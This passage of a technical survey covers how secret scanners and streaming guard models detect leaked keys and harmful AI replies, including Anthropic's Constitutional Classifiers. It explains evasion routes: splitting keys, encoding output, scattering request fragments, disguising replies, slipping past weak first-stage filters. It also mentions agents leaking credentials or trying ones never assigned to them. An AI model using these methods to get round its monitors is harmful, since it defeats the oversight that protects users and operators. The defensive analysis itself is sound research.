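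The score is highest when all the characters differ. Each then has a share of 1/*n*, and the formula gives log₂ *n*. A string of 16 characters can therefore score at most log₂ 16 = 4.0, so a threshold above 4.0 misses every string shorter than 17 characters, however random. The number of symbols in the alphabet also limits the score. GitHub's old tokens were 40 characters long but could never score above 4.0, because they were hexadecimal, which has only 16 symbols.

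Entropy is a poor detector of fragments because a string's length limits its score. If someone cuts a 40-character key into four pieces of ten, no piece can score above log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32. The word "background" has ten different letters and reaches that maximum. A threshold low enough to catch the fragments would also flag ordinary words, because the formula counts characters and ignores their order.

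The 178 bits in a GitHub token measure how many tokens the generator could have produced. But a scanner has only one string and must estimate randomness from its characters, so short strings provide little evidence.

Scanners therefore also use context, such as a variable called "db_password" next to the string. GitGuardian combines entropy with context, then applies a machine-learning filter to remove harmless strings that look like secrets. *Detecting Hard-Coded Credentials in Software Repositories via LLMs* (2025) used language models to turn code into numerical representations for a classifier. The classifier outperformed existing commercial and research tools in the paper's tests.

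In October 2026, GitHub added a context-aware model to push protection (*Purpose-built model for leaked secret detection*, 2026). Pogorelec (2026), in *GitHub adopts cheaper AI model to catch secrets developers leave in code*, reports that it is based on ModernBERT, a small language model that classifies text instead of writing it. Ozturkler and Fu (2026), in *GitHub’s model for secret detection*, report that the classifier cut the median scan time by 86%, which matters when a programmer is waiting for a push. They also report an 11.5% improvement in "weighted acceptance", GitHub's measure of detection quality, but that figure can't be converted into a false positive rate.

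*GitHub found 39M secret leaks in 2024* cites the best independent comparison, a 2023 study by Setu Kumar Basak and colleagues at North Carolina State University. In that study, 75% of the GitHub scanner's findings were real secrets, compared with 46% for the next best tool. This measure, precision, doesn't count the secrets a tool missed, and a scanner restricted to recognisable formats will tend to score well on it. Even so, one in four of the GitHub scanner's findings was wrong, far more than the token format alone would suggest.

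### Keys in parts and encoded keys

A program can assemble a key at runtime from two constants that each hold half of it. The first half has the prefix but no valid checksum, and the second has no prefix, so neither matches the full pattern. Programmers also split strings for innocent reasons, such as keeping lines short, so a split alone is weak evidence of an attack.

A scanner can join constants before searching, much as a compiler simplifies fixed expressions before a program runs. This works only if both halves of a secret are in the code that the scanner reads, so it fails when one half comes from another system or the program calculates it. The scanner could instead flag any "ghp_" with too few characters after it, but this would cause false alarms on the placeholders in documentation.

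Encoded keys are easier to detect when the scanner knows the encoding. In 2025, GitHub began detecting Base64 versions of four of its own token types (GitHub, 2025). The fixed prefix also helps, because the scanner can search for its three Base64 forms. For keys without a known format, an entropy filter may still flag the encoded string, but it will also flag images and certificates stored in Base64.

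Agents can leak a key without the key appearing in the code. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) examines skills, which are packages of instructions and code that extend an agent. It points out that a skill can contain a credential in plain-language instructions, or print one to the screen, which puts it in the model's context. Existing detectors mostly look for strings in source code. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) adds that agents can leak secrets in temporary outputs that nobody stores, so repository scans don't cover them.

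Both problems become smaller if the agent never has the key. A separate program can hold the key and add it to an approved request after the agent has written the rest. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) evaluates a design of this type. Such designs remain far from standard practice. *Agent Authenticator* cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, 53% of which relied on fixed keys or personal access tokens.

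### Decoy credentials

A decoy credential, also called a honeytoken or canary token, looks like a real key but gives access to nothing valuable. The defender places it where a thief would look, such as in a configuration file the agent can read, and has the issuing service report any attempt to use it. No legitimate program needs the decoy, so almost any attempt is suspicious.

A login with the decoy triggers the alarm, so detection does not depend on reading the agent's output. A thief can receive the decoy in fragments, in an unknown encoding or inside an encrypted file, but must restore the original string to log in. Decoys also largely avoid the base-rate problem, because a million harmless outputs produce no alarms if none leads to a login. If each agent session has its own decoy, the alarm also identifies the session that leaked.

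The main drawback of decoys is that the alarm comes after the leak, and only if the thief tries a decoy. Suppose a file holds one real key and four decoys that look the same. A thief who tries one at random has a 20% chance of getting in unnoticed. A thief who asks the agent for the key it actually uses avoids the decoys. Decoys also don't help with harmful content or customer records, which people can exploit without logging in anywhere.

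Decoy credentials can still cause false alarms. A scanner that finds a decoy and tests whether it works will set off the alarm, so the defender has to exempt the company's own scanners. An agent searching for a working password may also try the decoy without any outsider involved, but that alarm is useful because the agent has used a credential nobody assigned to it.

### How many secrets leak

GitHub counted more than 39 million leaked secrets across its service in 2024, and GitGuardian reported 23.8 million in new public commits that year. The two counts cover different material and come from different detectors, so neither confirms the other. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* calls GitGuardian's count a vendor measurement rather than a census because it depends on what the company's detectors cover and how they treat duplicates.

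GitGuardian counted 28.65 million secrets for 2025, which it describes as a 34% rise. The rise is about 20% if compared with the 23.8 million it originally published for 2024. The company had reprocessed its older data with a better filter for false positives, and the 34% implies a revised 2024 total of about 21.4 million, some 10% below the original. Public commits grew by 43% in 2025, so leaks per commit fell.

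GitGuardian also put the 2025 leak rate at 3.2% for commits that named Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, as co-author, compared with 1.5% for all public commits. Claude Code's monthly rate peaked at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits in August and fell to 13 by December, about the same as for human programmers.

These numbers are inconsistent. A yearly average of 32 per 1,000 can't be higher than the worst month's rate, especially since Claude Code made far more commits in December than at the start of the year. GitGuardian must have counted the two series differently, so the claim that AI-assisted commits leak twice as often is less certain than it looks. The autumn decline is better supported because it comes from a single series.

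The comparison also doesn't isolate the agent's contribution. For much of the year, Claude Code's commits had about twice as many lines as human ones, so each had more chances to contain a key. The people using it may also have been less experienced, and GitGuardian notes that developers decide what to accept and push. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* finds no adequate benchmark for leaks under realistic working conditions. GitGuardian's data also end before agents began drafting 40% of pull requests.

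## Guard models that judge a reply while it is being written

Weapon instructions have no prefix or checksum that a scanner could search for, and they share many words with safety advice. Companies therefore detect harmful content with guard models, which are language models trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. Many guard models were trained on complete replies and need a complete reply to judge well. When a reply is streamed, the user has already read most of it by the time it is complete.

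### Why half a reply is hard to judge

Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, distinguish full detection, which judges a complete reply, from partial detection, which judges it while the model is still writing. The easiest way to do partial detection is to run a full-detection classifier after every token, as if the reply ended there. To measure how much worse classifiers perform this way, they trained several on complete replies and tested each on both tasks.

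Their main measure was F1, which is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where precision *P* is the share of flagged replies that are harmful and recall *R* is the share of harmful replies that the classifier flags. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 for harmful replies and the F1 for safe ones. Qwen2.5 is a family of open language models from Alibaba, with sizes given in billions of parameters.

| Classifier | Macro F1, complete replies | Macro F1, growing replies | Safe replies wrongly flagged while growing |
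|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, 0.4B | 96.4 | 93.2 | 9.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 95.7 | 88.8 | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 98.2 | 87.8 | 20.8% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 92.8 | 78.6 | 36.8% |

Most of the drop in performance came from false alarms. The 7B classifier still caught 98.4% of harmful replies, but it also flagged more than a third of the safe ones, even though a reply counted as harmful only after ten tokens had scored at least 0.9.

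Part of the reason is that the classifier has many chances to make a mistake as the reply grows. It also wasn't trained on texts that broke off mid-sentence. After a few words of a reply, it has little to go on except the user's request. In the data that Li and colleagues used, 98.8% of harmful replies answered a harmful prompt, but so did 37.5% of safe replies. A rule that ignored the reply and flagged every answer to a harmful prompt would therefore have done about as well as the 7B classifier. This may be a coincidence, but we would expect a similar result if the classifier flagged whatever followed a dangerous request, including a refusal.

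Yu and colleagues found a similar problem when they tested two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard on their own benchmark, which includes models' reasoning as well as their answers. The version for complete replies flagged 45% of safe replies at some point, compared with 13% for the streaming version. On BeaverTails, an older benchmark, the rates were 14% and 11%. Reasoning text may be especially misleading because a model can discuss a dangerous request at length before declining it.

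### The Streaming Content Monitor

Li and colleagues built the Streaming Content Monitor (SCM) to learn from unfinished text. They needed training data that labelled the harmful words in each reply, but existing datasets with such labels contained mostly short texts written by people, so they made FineHarm, a set of about 29,000 prompts with replies.

The replies came from an existing safety dataset and from a language model without safety training. Three automated moderation tools voted on whether each reply was harmful, and a language model then labelled each sentence. Within harmful sentences, a rule marked all nouns, verbs and adjectives as harmful and all other words as harmless. For example, in a sentence about finding a victim's email address, "email" and "address" count as harmful.

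They also tried two other ways of labelling words. One compared how likely each word was under a safety-trained model and an uncensored one. The other asked GPT-4o-mini to delete words until the reply was harmless. A monitor trained with the noun-and-verb rule reached a macro F1 of 97.9, compared with 89.9 and 92.8 for monitors trained with these alternatives. But this score measures only verdicts on whole replies, so it doesn't show that the rule picks the right words.

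SCM consists of a Qwen2.5 model with two small scorers on top. The token scorer estimates the probability that the latest token is harmful, given the prompt and the reply so far. The whole-reply scorer judges the complete reply and is needed only during training. Both scorers use the same Qwen2.5 model, so training it to judge complete replies also changes the information it provides to the token scorer.

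Training minimises a weighted sum of three penalties:

L = α·L_tok + (1 − α)·L_hol + β·L_logic

L_tok penalises wrong token scores and L_hol penalises wrong whole-reply scores. L_logic penalises contradictions between the two. If *h* is the whole-reply score and *m* is the highest token score, then

L_logic = −log(1 − *h* + *h*·*m*)

Suppose the whole-reply scorer gives a reply a 90% probability of being harmful, but the highest token score is only 0.2. The expression in brackets is 1 − 0.9 + 0.18 = 0.28, and the penalty is 1.27. If the highest token score is 0.9 instead, the penalty falls to 0.09.

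Li and colleagues also wanted to rule out the opposite contradiction, a harmful token in a safe reply. But with *h* = 0.1 and *m* = 0.9, the penalty is only 0.01, so the formula mainly discourages missed harm. Consistent with this, removing L_logic lowered the share of harmful replies that the 7B version caught from 97.2% to 92.4% and made its false alarms slightly rarer.

SCM stops a reply once it has counted *k* harmful tokens. Raising *k* from 1 to 10 increased precision from about 0.84 to 0.98 but lowered recall from about 0.99 to 0.91. Li and colleagues suggest a low *k* for children's products and a higher one for customer service. They used *k* = 4 for their main results.

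The count never resets, so false stops become more likely as replies get longer. Suppose each token of a safe reply has an independent 0.1% chance of being scored harmful. With *k* = 4, the monitor would wrongly stop about 0.03% of 300-token replies but 35% of 3,000-token replies. An agent that writes long reports would need a different rule, such as counting only recent tokens.

### What the 18% figure measures

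All three sizes of SCM scored a macro F1 above 95, which was close to or better than the scores for full detection. On average, SCM stopped harmful replies after 18% of their tokens, and it stopped about half of them within the first 10%.

The F1 score compares verdicts on whole replies, so the crude word labels do not enter it directly. But the labels for whole replies are automated too, so the score partly measures agreement with other classifiers. Data filtering probably affects the score more. Li and colleagues kept a safe reply only if the language model had labelled every sentence in it as safe, which left 16,245 of 29,564 safe replies. The test set is a tenth of the filtered data, so it lacks many of the borderline replies that cause false alarms.

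The 18% figure is a position in the reply and doesn't show where the harm began. In *NExT-Guard*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked people to mark the first harmful token in 300 replies. Both SCM and Qwen3Guard's streaming version tended to stop before that point. Stopping a harmful reply early is fine, but a monitor that reacts to the topic will also stop harmless replies on the same topic. Training on labels that mark "email" as harmful encourages a monitor to react this way.

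*PGuard* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) retested SCM's 7B version on eight benchmarks. Its F1 for harmful replies was 97.3 on FineHarm but averaged 78.2 across all eight. It also flagged 9% of harmless replies from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Both teams that retested SCM have a competing guard, but they agree that SCM does much worse away from its own data.

### Other ways to learn when to stop

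Qwen3Guard's streaming version is trained to detect the point where a reply becomes unsafe. Its training data label every token before that point as safe and every later token as unsafe or controversial. It stops a reply only after two unsafe verdicts in a row, so that a single odd score doesn't trigger a stop.

Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) trained their guard, StreamGuard, to forecast harm instead (*Predict, Don't React*). Its training target for an unfinished reply is the average harmfulness of the reply's possible continuations. They estimated this by having four language models write four continuations each and scoring all 16 with Qwen3Guard. If 12 continuations scored 1 and the others 0, the target would be 0.75. The opening "To build a bomb, first you must" contains no instructions yet, but it should get a high score because most continuations would be harmful.

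In a test on 813 harmful replies with the harmful sentences already marked, StreamGuard stopped 92.6% by the end of the marked passage and missed 4.9%. Qwen3Guard stopped 89.9% in time and missed 7.9%. Their false positive rates on a separate set of harmless replies were almost the same, at 4.5% and 4.6%, so StreamGuard's advantage did not come from flagging more replies in general. But the test counts any stop before the end of the marked passage as on time, however early, and StreamGuard inherits Qwen3Guard's classification of what is harmful.

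Kavumba and colleagues also tried using the worst of the 16 continuations as the training target. StreamGuard then stopped 95.1% of the harmful replies in time, but its false positive rate rose to 6.8%. Almost any opening can lead to a harmful continuation, so a guard trained on worst cases also flags some harmless text.

Fang and colleagues avoid token labels altogether. Their system, NExT-Guard, starts from a guard trained on complete replies and reads its internal state at each token. A sparse autoencoder, a tool from interpretability research, turns that state into a long list of features, of which only a few are active at a time. Many features correspond to a recognisable concept. To find the ones related to harm, they compared each feature's peak activation in safe and unsafe samples:

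*s* = (mean in unsafe − mean in safe) / (spread in unsafe + spread in safe)

"Spread" here is the standard deviation. A feature scores highly if it is consistently stronger in unsafe text. NExT-Guard typically keeps the top 32 features. At each token, it adds up their activations, weighted by *s*, and stops the reply if the sum passes a threshold. A company could adapt the guard to a new kind of harm by choosing new features, without retraining it.

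SentGuard, from Yu and colleagues, judges a reply sentence by sentence. They trained it on 62,000 full and partial conversations, with extra examples cut off near the first unsafe sentence. Adding the partial conversations raised the share of harmful replies it caught within two sentences from 61% to 89% on one benchmark. Swapping the underlying model for others of 3 to 30 billion parameters made almost no difference on their own benchmark, which suggests that training data matter more than model size.

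### Reading the served model's own states

All of these guards run a second language model alongside the one writing the reply. PGuard, from Lin and colleagues at Alibaba, instead uses an activation probe, a small classifier that reads the internal states the model writing the reply already computes.

PGuard takes these states from three of the model's layers. Its simplest version judges each token's state separately, while two others also keep a running summary of earlier tokens. On an 8B model, the best version with a summary reached an average F1 of 85.8 on harmful replies, compared with 81.5 for the simplest version. The summary also made verdicts steadier. With one type of summary, about 93% of flagged samples had a run of at least 50 tokens with high risk scores, versus 60–69% without a summary.

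Running a separate guard model raised the resources needed to serve replies to as much as 2.7 times the original. PGuard reduced output speed by at most 2.3% on a model with 122 billion parameters. To save computation, PGuard can update its summary at every token but calculate a risk score only at every tenth, which can delay the scoring of a harmful token by up to nine tokens.

Only someone who runs the model can install PGuard, because a company that uses a model through an API normally has no access to its internal states. An operator who switches to another model has to choose the layers and train the classifier again.

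Lin and colleagues also tested PGuard as a first filter, with a slower guard reviewing whatever it flagged. On a set of ordinary instructions, PGuard alone blocked 0.215% of harmless replies, and the review cut this to 0.056%. The second guard checked only about one reply in 500. Because the second guard cannot catch what PGuard misses, the first filter has to be sensitive.

### How far the scores can be compared

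The table shows the average F1 for harmful replies in three guards' original results and in later tests by other teams:

| Guard | Original results | Fang and colleagues | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCM, 7B | 97.2 | 74.5 | 78.2 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 8B | 80.4 | 75.7 | 83.0 |
| NExT-Guard | 84.3 | same | 63.4 |

NExT-Guard fell the furthest in the retest, where it wrongly flagged 44% of harmless replies on two benchmarks designed to provoke false alarms. The comparison may be unfair, because Lin and colleagues had to set its threshold themselves, with no official setting available, and ran it on a general model instead of a guard. But its original lead depended on a single benchmark, SafeRLHF, where it scored 88.8 and no other guard passed 64. On the other two benchmarks, it averaged 82.1, slightly below the 83.7 of a smaller Qwen3Guard streaming model.

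Qwen3Guard's 8B streaming model scores 62 on SafeRLHF in one paper and 93 in the other, so the two teams must have used different samples or labels.

Benchmarks also differ in what they count as harmful. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, treating controversial prompts as unsafe raised the F1 of the 8B version that judges complete texts from 76 to 91 on one benchmark but lowered it from 81 to 69 on another. A company choosing a guard would learn more from testing it on a sample of its own traffic than from a difference of two or three points in a published average.

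False alarms are a weakness of the whole group. *FreoStream* (2026), which proposes another streaming guard, identifies two main limitations of existing ones: they block sensitive but harmless text, and they perform worse under jailbreaks. SentGuard's false positive rate averages 7.41%, but ranges from 4.5% on one benchmark to 15.2% on another. PGuard's versions flagged 2.3% to 2.8% of harmless replies across two sets of everyday conversations.

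### The delay a guard adds

A guard that runs alongside the model keeps up if it can judge a token before the next one appears. Kavumba and colleagues express this as a ratio:

ρ = guard time per decision / generation time per token

In measurements of StreamGuard, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters took 9.8 milliseconds per token, and one with 70 billion took 99.2. StreamGuard took between 2.4 and 9.5 milliseconds, depending on its size. The slowest version therefore took 0.97 times as long as the smaller Llama model and about 0.1 times as long as the larger one.

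If ρ is below 1, the verdict on a token arrives before the next token does. If ρ is higher, about ⌈ρ⌉ − 1 extra tokens get through, where ⌈ρ⌉ is ρ rounded up. With the smaller model, a guard that took 25 milliseconds would have a ρ of 2.6, so the user would see two more tokens after the harmful one. These figures are averages. When ρ is 0.97, the guard has 0.3 milliseconds to spare per token, and a brief slowdown on a busy server would use that up.

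If the application shows each token immediately, even a fast guard cannot take back a harmful token the user has already seen. Under SCM's rule, the user sees four harmful tokens before the reply stops, and under Qwen3Guard's, two. That hardly matters for a long set of instructions, but it does for a short password. To withhold these tokens too, the application needs a hold-back buffer, which keeps output from the user until the guard has judged it.

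Yu and colleagues replayed replies in a simulation to calculate how much delay a buffer adds. The average reply had 160 tokens in 16 chunks, and each call to SentGuard took 36 milliseconds. If the model waits for every verdict, the calls add 16 × 36 = 576 milliseconds. If the guard checks each chunk while the model writes the next, they add only 36 milliseconds. At 160 tokens per second, a ten-token chunk takes 62.5 milliseconds to write, so every check except the last finishes while the model is still writing.

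At 320 tokens per second, the model writes a chunk in 31 milliseconds. The guard falls almost 5 milliseconds further behind with each chunk, and the total delay in the simulation rose to 102.5 milliseconds. A faster model therefore needs a faster guard or larger chunks.

These totals measure when the reply ends, but a reader may care more about when it begins. At 20 tokens per second, the first ten tokens take half a second to write. With the buffer, the reader waits that half second plus another 36 milliseconds for the check before seeing anything, and longer if the first sentence is longer. Without the buffer, the first word would appear after about 50 milliseconds.

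### Sliding windows

A guard can also check text in fixed-size pieces. Alibaba Cloud's *Solution for stream-based content moderation of large model outputs* describes two methods. One collects *N* characters, checks them as a batch and starts again. The other uses a sliding window, checking the most recent *N* characters each time *X* new ones arrive.

Checking a reply in batches can cut a harmful phrase in two. A sliding window of 200 characters that moves 50 at a time avoids this for any phrase of up to 151 characters, because at least one window contains all of it. However, the guard then reads most of the text four times. Alibaba Cloud says the window improves accuracy, but for batches it recommends its fastest service, which takes under 100 milliseconds per check. Applications have to send a conversation identifier with every piece so that the service can link the checks.

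When a check finds harmful text that is already on the screen, Alibaba Cloud advises removing it or replacing it with a prepared answer. This limits how long the text is visible, but the user may already have read or copied it. If the text contained an image link, the browser may also have already requested the image.

SCM, StreamGuard and SentGuard judge each new piece together with the prompt and the entire reply so far, not just a short window, so they can connect a sentence at the end with one at the beginning. But Li and colleagues trained SCM on at most 4,096 tokens of input, and how well it works on longer texts is unknown.

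### Text for a reader and calls to a tool

Partial detection is a compromise that lets people read a reply without waiting for it to be finished and checked. Tool calls don't need it, because they can't run until their arguments are complete. Checking each finished call would take 36 milliseconds at SentGuard's speed, which would add less than two seconds to a run of 50 consecutive calls.

For tool calls, a company can therefore use a guard trained for full detection and avoid the extra false alarms on unfinished text. It could also use a slower, more accurate guard, since few people watch an agent work word by word. Blocking is also more valuable for tool calls, because an email or a payment may be impossible to undo.

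But these guards were trained on conversations, and tool calls look very different. A tool call may consist of just a web address and a few parameters, with no harmful text. Fang and colleagues mention stopping unsafe tool calls as future work. Yu and colleagues developed and tested SentGuard only on text replies.

### Secrets, encodings and split payloads

None of the papers on SCM, Qwen3Guard, StreamGuard, NExT-Guard, SentGuard and PGuard reports a test on leaked passwords or keys, on encoded replies, or on harmful text split across several outputs. Their scores apply only to readable harmful replies to a user and can't be used to estimate how many secrets an agent could leak past these guards.

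Some of the benchmarks include privacy violations, and PGuard's list of risks covers stolen credentials and trade secrets. But a guard that judges meaning can't identify a particular 40-character string as the company's access key unless someone supplies that information. Exact matching is better suited to that job. Frost similarly distinguishes learned guards from his own method, which applies fixed text rules to a stream and gives the same result as checking the buffered text. That guarantee covers only the written rules, and the method can't detect a paraphrase. A company that worries about both secrets and harmful content needs both kinds of monitor.

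These guards should catch split payloads most easily when all the pieces are readable and in the same reply, because most of the guards read everything written so far. If the pieces are in separate replies or tool calls, a guard can connect them only if the application also gives it the earlier outputs.

Encoded replies are probably harder for guards to judge. SCM learned to react to nouns and verbs in harmful sentences, and Base64 text contains neither. A guard may have learned to read common encodings, but it is usually much smaller than the model it monitors, so the larger model may be able to write in a code that the guard can't follow. PGuard could have an advantage because it reads the model's internal states, which may still represent the meaning of a harmful text that the model encodes. Nobody has tested this for PGuard, and Lin and colleagues warn that an attack may succeed without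 leaving a clear enough signal in those states. Their jailbreak tests used fixed sets of prompts, whereas a real attacker can keep changing the prompt until one works.

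## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

The guards in the previous section have no published results on disguised replies. Anthropic has published results for Constitutional Classifiers, the system that guards its Claude models, because it paid outsiders to attack the system and disguising replies was one of the methods that worked. The classifiers look for dangerous knowledge, mainly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and not for leaked passwords or customer records. Claude models come in several sizes, including Haiku (small), Sonnet (medium) and Opus (large).

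### The 2025 system

The name comes from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what the model may and may not help with. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) gives an example for chemical weapons, in which the rules permit explanations of high-school chemistry and forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training wrote requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless replies. To vary these examples, the researchers had models translate and paraphrase them, rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, and invent new attacks. Covering a new danger therefore requires writing new rules and retraining, but not collecting real incidents.

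Sharma and colleagues trained two classifiers on this data. The input classifier reads the user's prompt. The output classifier reads only the reply, so it may fail to interpret an encoded one. To compensate, they also trained the input classifier to block prompts that try to set up a code with the model or ask for a reply that nobody could understand without the prompt.

The output classifier works on a stream. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful, and the system stops the reply once an estimate passes a threshold. Training minimised

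L = λ·L_next + Σₜ BCE(*y*, *p*ₜ)

Here *y* is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for a harmless one, and *p*ₜ is the estimate after *t* tokens. BCE stands for binary cross-entropy, which is −log *p*ₜ for a harmful reply and −log(1 − *p*ₜ) for a harmless one, so confident mistakes get the largest penalty. L_next is the usual penalty for predicting the next token badly. Including it, with weight λ, helps keep the classifier from overfitting.

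Stopping a reply is final, so one high score matters even if all the later ones are low. During training, Sharma and colleagues therefore gradually replaced the current score with the highest score so far. They made the change gradually because using only the highest score means that only the highest-scoring token provides feedback, which can make training unstable.

For the first large test, Anthropic invited outsiders to red-team a prototype, or attack it to find weaknesses. They looked for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to most of the dangerous questions in a field. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on ten questions, with rewards of up to $15,000. Nobody found a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai,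 which made it too strict for real use.

One report did look like a universal jailbreak until the researchers found a bug in the system. After the output classifier correctly flagged a reply as harmful, the system kept sending the user up to 128 more tokens of it, or nearly 100 words.

The next version used smaller classifiers and had more detailed rules about harmless content. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), this version cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. It needed 23.7% more computation than an unguarded model. It also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 extra refusals in the sample of 5,000 conversations, which is too few to be statistically significant.

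Human attackers were harder to stop. In a public demonstration in February 2025, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Four participants got detailed answers to all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The successful strategies included encoding the reply and replacing dangerous words with harmless ones. Conditions favoured the attackers. An automatic grader told them which answers were detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions to learn whether they worked. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week.

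### Scattered requests and disguised replies

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two weaknesses that Anthropic found in further tests. One is that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking fragments and scatter them through a long, otherwise innocent input, such as a program's source code. The input classifier doesn't block the fragments, and the model puts the request together when it answers.

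The other weakness is that an attacker can have the model disguise its reply with metaphors, or with harmless-sounding names for dangerous chemicals. Anyone who has the prompt can translate the reply back, but the output classifier doesn't see the prompt. An attack that uses both methods can get past both classifiers, because each reads only half of the conversation.

Attacks that break up a question and disguise the reply make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tested two such attacks on Claude Opus 4 using GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The model answered 74.2% correctly with ordinary prompts, but 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other. Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%.

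A loss of that size matters to someone trying to make a weapon, who needs many correct steps in a row and may not be able to spot a wrong one. However, the difference between the two attacks suggests that the loss depends on the method, and Cunningham and colleagues expect that attackers can find methods with smaller losses. Neither of their attacks used a disguise that makes sense only alongside the prompt. The loss from that kind of disguise is unknown and could be small if the model only has to swap a few names.

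The drop in capability caused by encoding does little to protect secrets. An agent that leaks a 40-character key only has to copy it and perhaps apply a simple rule to each character. This takes no scientific reasoning, so the agent could probably do it correctly even in a format that severely degrades its answers about chemistry.

### Judging the reply together with the prompt

The January 2026 redesign started from an exchange classifier, which judges the reply together with the prompt. It first checks the prompt alone, as the old input classifier did. While the model writes, it checks the reply in batches of tokens, in the context of the whole conversation. The server stores the classifier's computations on earlier text, so that text doesn't have to be reprocessed with every batch.

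A harmless-sounding name for a dangerous chemical looks much more suspicious next to a prompt that asks for such names. Requests scattered in fragments also become easier to detect once the model starts to answer, because the model often reassembles the fragments in its reply, and the result tends to resemble the ciphers that the classifier has learned to block.

The exchange classifier needed no special training. Cunningham and colleagues gave their input classifier the replies as well as the inputs. They dropped the output classifier to keep the system simple, although it could run alongside the exchange classifier.

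In principle, a classifier that reads the whole conversation has access to every code defined in it. It is less certain that the exchange classifier could decode the messages, because it was a version of Haiku 3.5 guarding the much larger Opus 4. The classifier also judges one conversation at a time, so it cannot connect harmless-looking parts of a task that a user spreads over several conversations.

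In red-teaming, attackers found serious weaknesses less than half as often per attempt as they had with the old pair of classifiers. The safeguards needed about 50% more computation because a model the size of Haiku now read the replies, replacing a smaller one.

### A cheap check before an expensive one

Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade to reduce computation. A small classifier screens every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a larger, more accurate classifier, which decides whether to refuse. A false alarm at the first stage uses some extra computing time but doesn't bother the user, so the small classifier can be oversensitive.

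The first-stage model used about a third as much compute per exchange as the second, and it passed on about 10% of the traffic. If the second stage uses 1 unit of compute for each exchange it receives, the average exchange uses ⅓ of a unit in the first stage and 0.1 in the second. The first stage therefore accounts for about 77% of the total, so making the second stage more efficient would have saved little.

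The new system cost 5.4 times less than the single exchange classifier. Only part of that saving came from the cascade, because the second stage, which used the newer Haiku 4.5 and a more efficient setup, would have cut the cost by a factor of three by itself.

As with PGuard, the second stage can't catch what the first misses. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the first threshold low enough to catch the vast majority of examples from Anthropic's own red-teaming. That protects against attacks similar to those examples, but an attacker with a new method needs to evade only the weaker first-stage model.

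### Probes on the model's activations

The final version replaced the small first-stage classifier with a linear probe. Like PGuard, the probe takes the guarded model's internal states, or activations, as input. These depend on everything the model has processed so far, so the probe also evaluates the reply in context.

"Linear" means that the probe only calculates a weighted sum. At token *t* it computes

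*z*ₜ = *w*·*a*ₜ + *b*

where *a*ₜ is the list of activations from all the model's layers, *w* is a list of learned weights and *b* is a constant. The score *z*ₜ, called a logit, converts to a probability through σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). A logit of −4 corresponds to a 2% probability of harm, 0 to 50%, and 2 to 88%.

This takes very little computation. With 46 layers of 4,096 activations each, the sum takes about 2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token. A separate guard model with four billion parameters would need about eight billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

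#### Smoothing over 16 tokens

Scores for single tokens can jump around, and in a stream one high score is enough to end a harmless reply. During training, Cunningham and colleagues therefore averaged each logit with the 15 before it:

*z̄*ₜ = (*z*ₜ + *z*ₜ₋₁ + … + *z*ₜ₋₁₅) / 16

Suppose 15 tokens have a logit of −4 and one stray token has a logit of 8. Alone, the stray token would get a probability of 99.97%. The average logit is (8 − 60)/16 = −3.25, which corresponds to about 4%, so the reply continues.

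Smoothing also delays detection. If the logits jump from −4 to 4 at the start of a harmful passage, the 16-token average doesn't become positive until the ninth harmful token. This delay matters little if the passage is a page of instructions, but a probe trained to detect leaked secrets would need a shorter window or a hold-back buffer, since many passwords are no longer than nine tokens.

In live use, the probe instead keeps an exponential moving average, which mixes each new logit into a running score. This requires storing one number per conversation, whereas an exact average would require storing the last 16 logits. Cunningham and colleagues tried several window sizes in training. A window of 16 worked best, and much longer windows made the probe worse.

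#### The softmax-weighted loss

The training labels cover whole exchanges and don't show where the harm begins. Suppose two replies start with the same harmless introduction, but only one goes on to give dangerous instructions. If the loss counts every token equally, the probe learns to score the introduction at 50%, because one of the two exchanges is labeled harmful. A good probe should give the introduction a low score.

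Cunningham and colleagues solved this by giving more weight to the tokens with the highest scores:

L = Σₜ *w*ₜ · BCE(*y*, σ(*z̄*ₜ))

*w*ₜ = exp(*z̄*ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(*z̄*ₛ/τ)

A softmax sets the token weights *w*ₜ, so they add up to 1. The temperature τ controls how uneven they are. When τ is near zero, the highest-scoring token gets almost all the weight, and when τ is very large, all tokens get nearly equal weight. Anthropic used τ = 1.

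For example, a reply with only three smoothed logits, −4, −4 and 2, has weights of about 0.0025, 0.0025 and 0.995. If the reply is harmful, the loss is 0.15, compared with 2.72 if all three tokens counted equally. Rating the introduction harmless adds very little to the loss, as long as the probe recognises the harmful part.

If the same reply is harmless, the loss is 2.12, compared with 0.72 with equal weights. One confident false alarm now produces a high loss even if the probe was right about every other token. This weighting suits streaming, where a single flag cuts off the rest of the reply.

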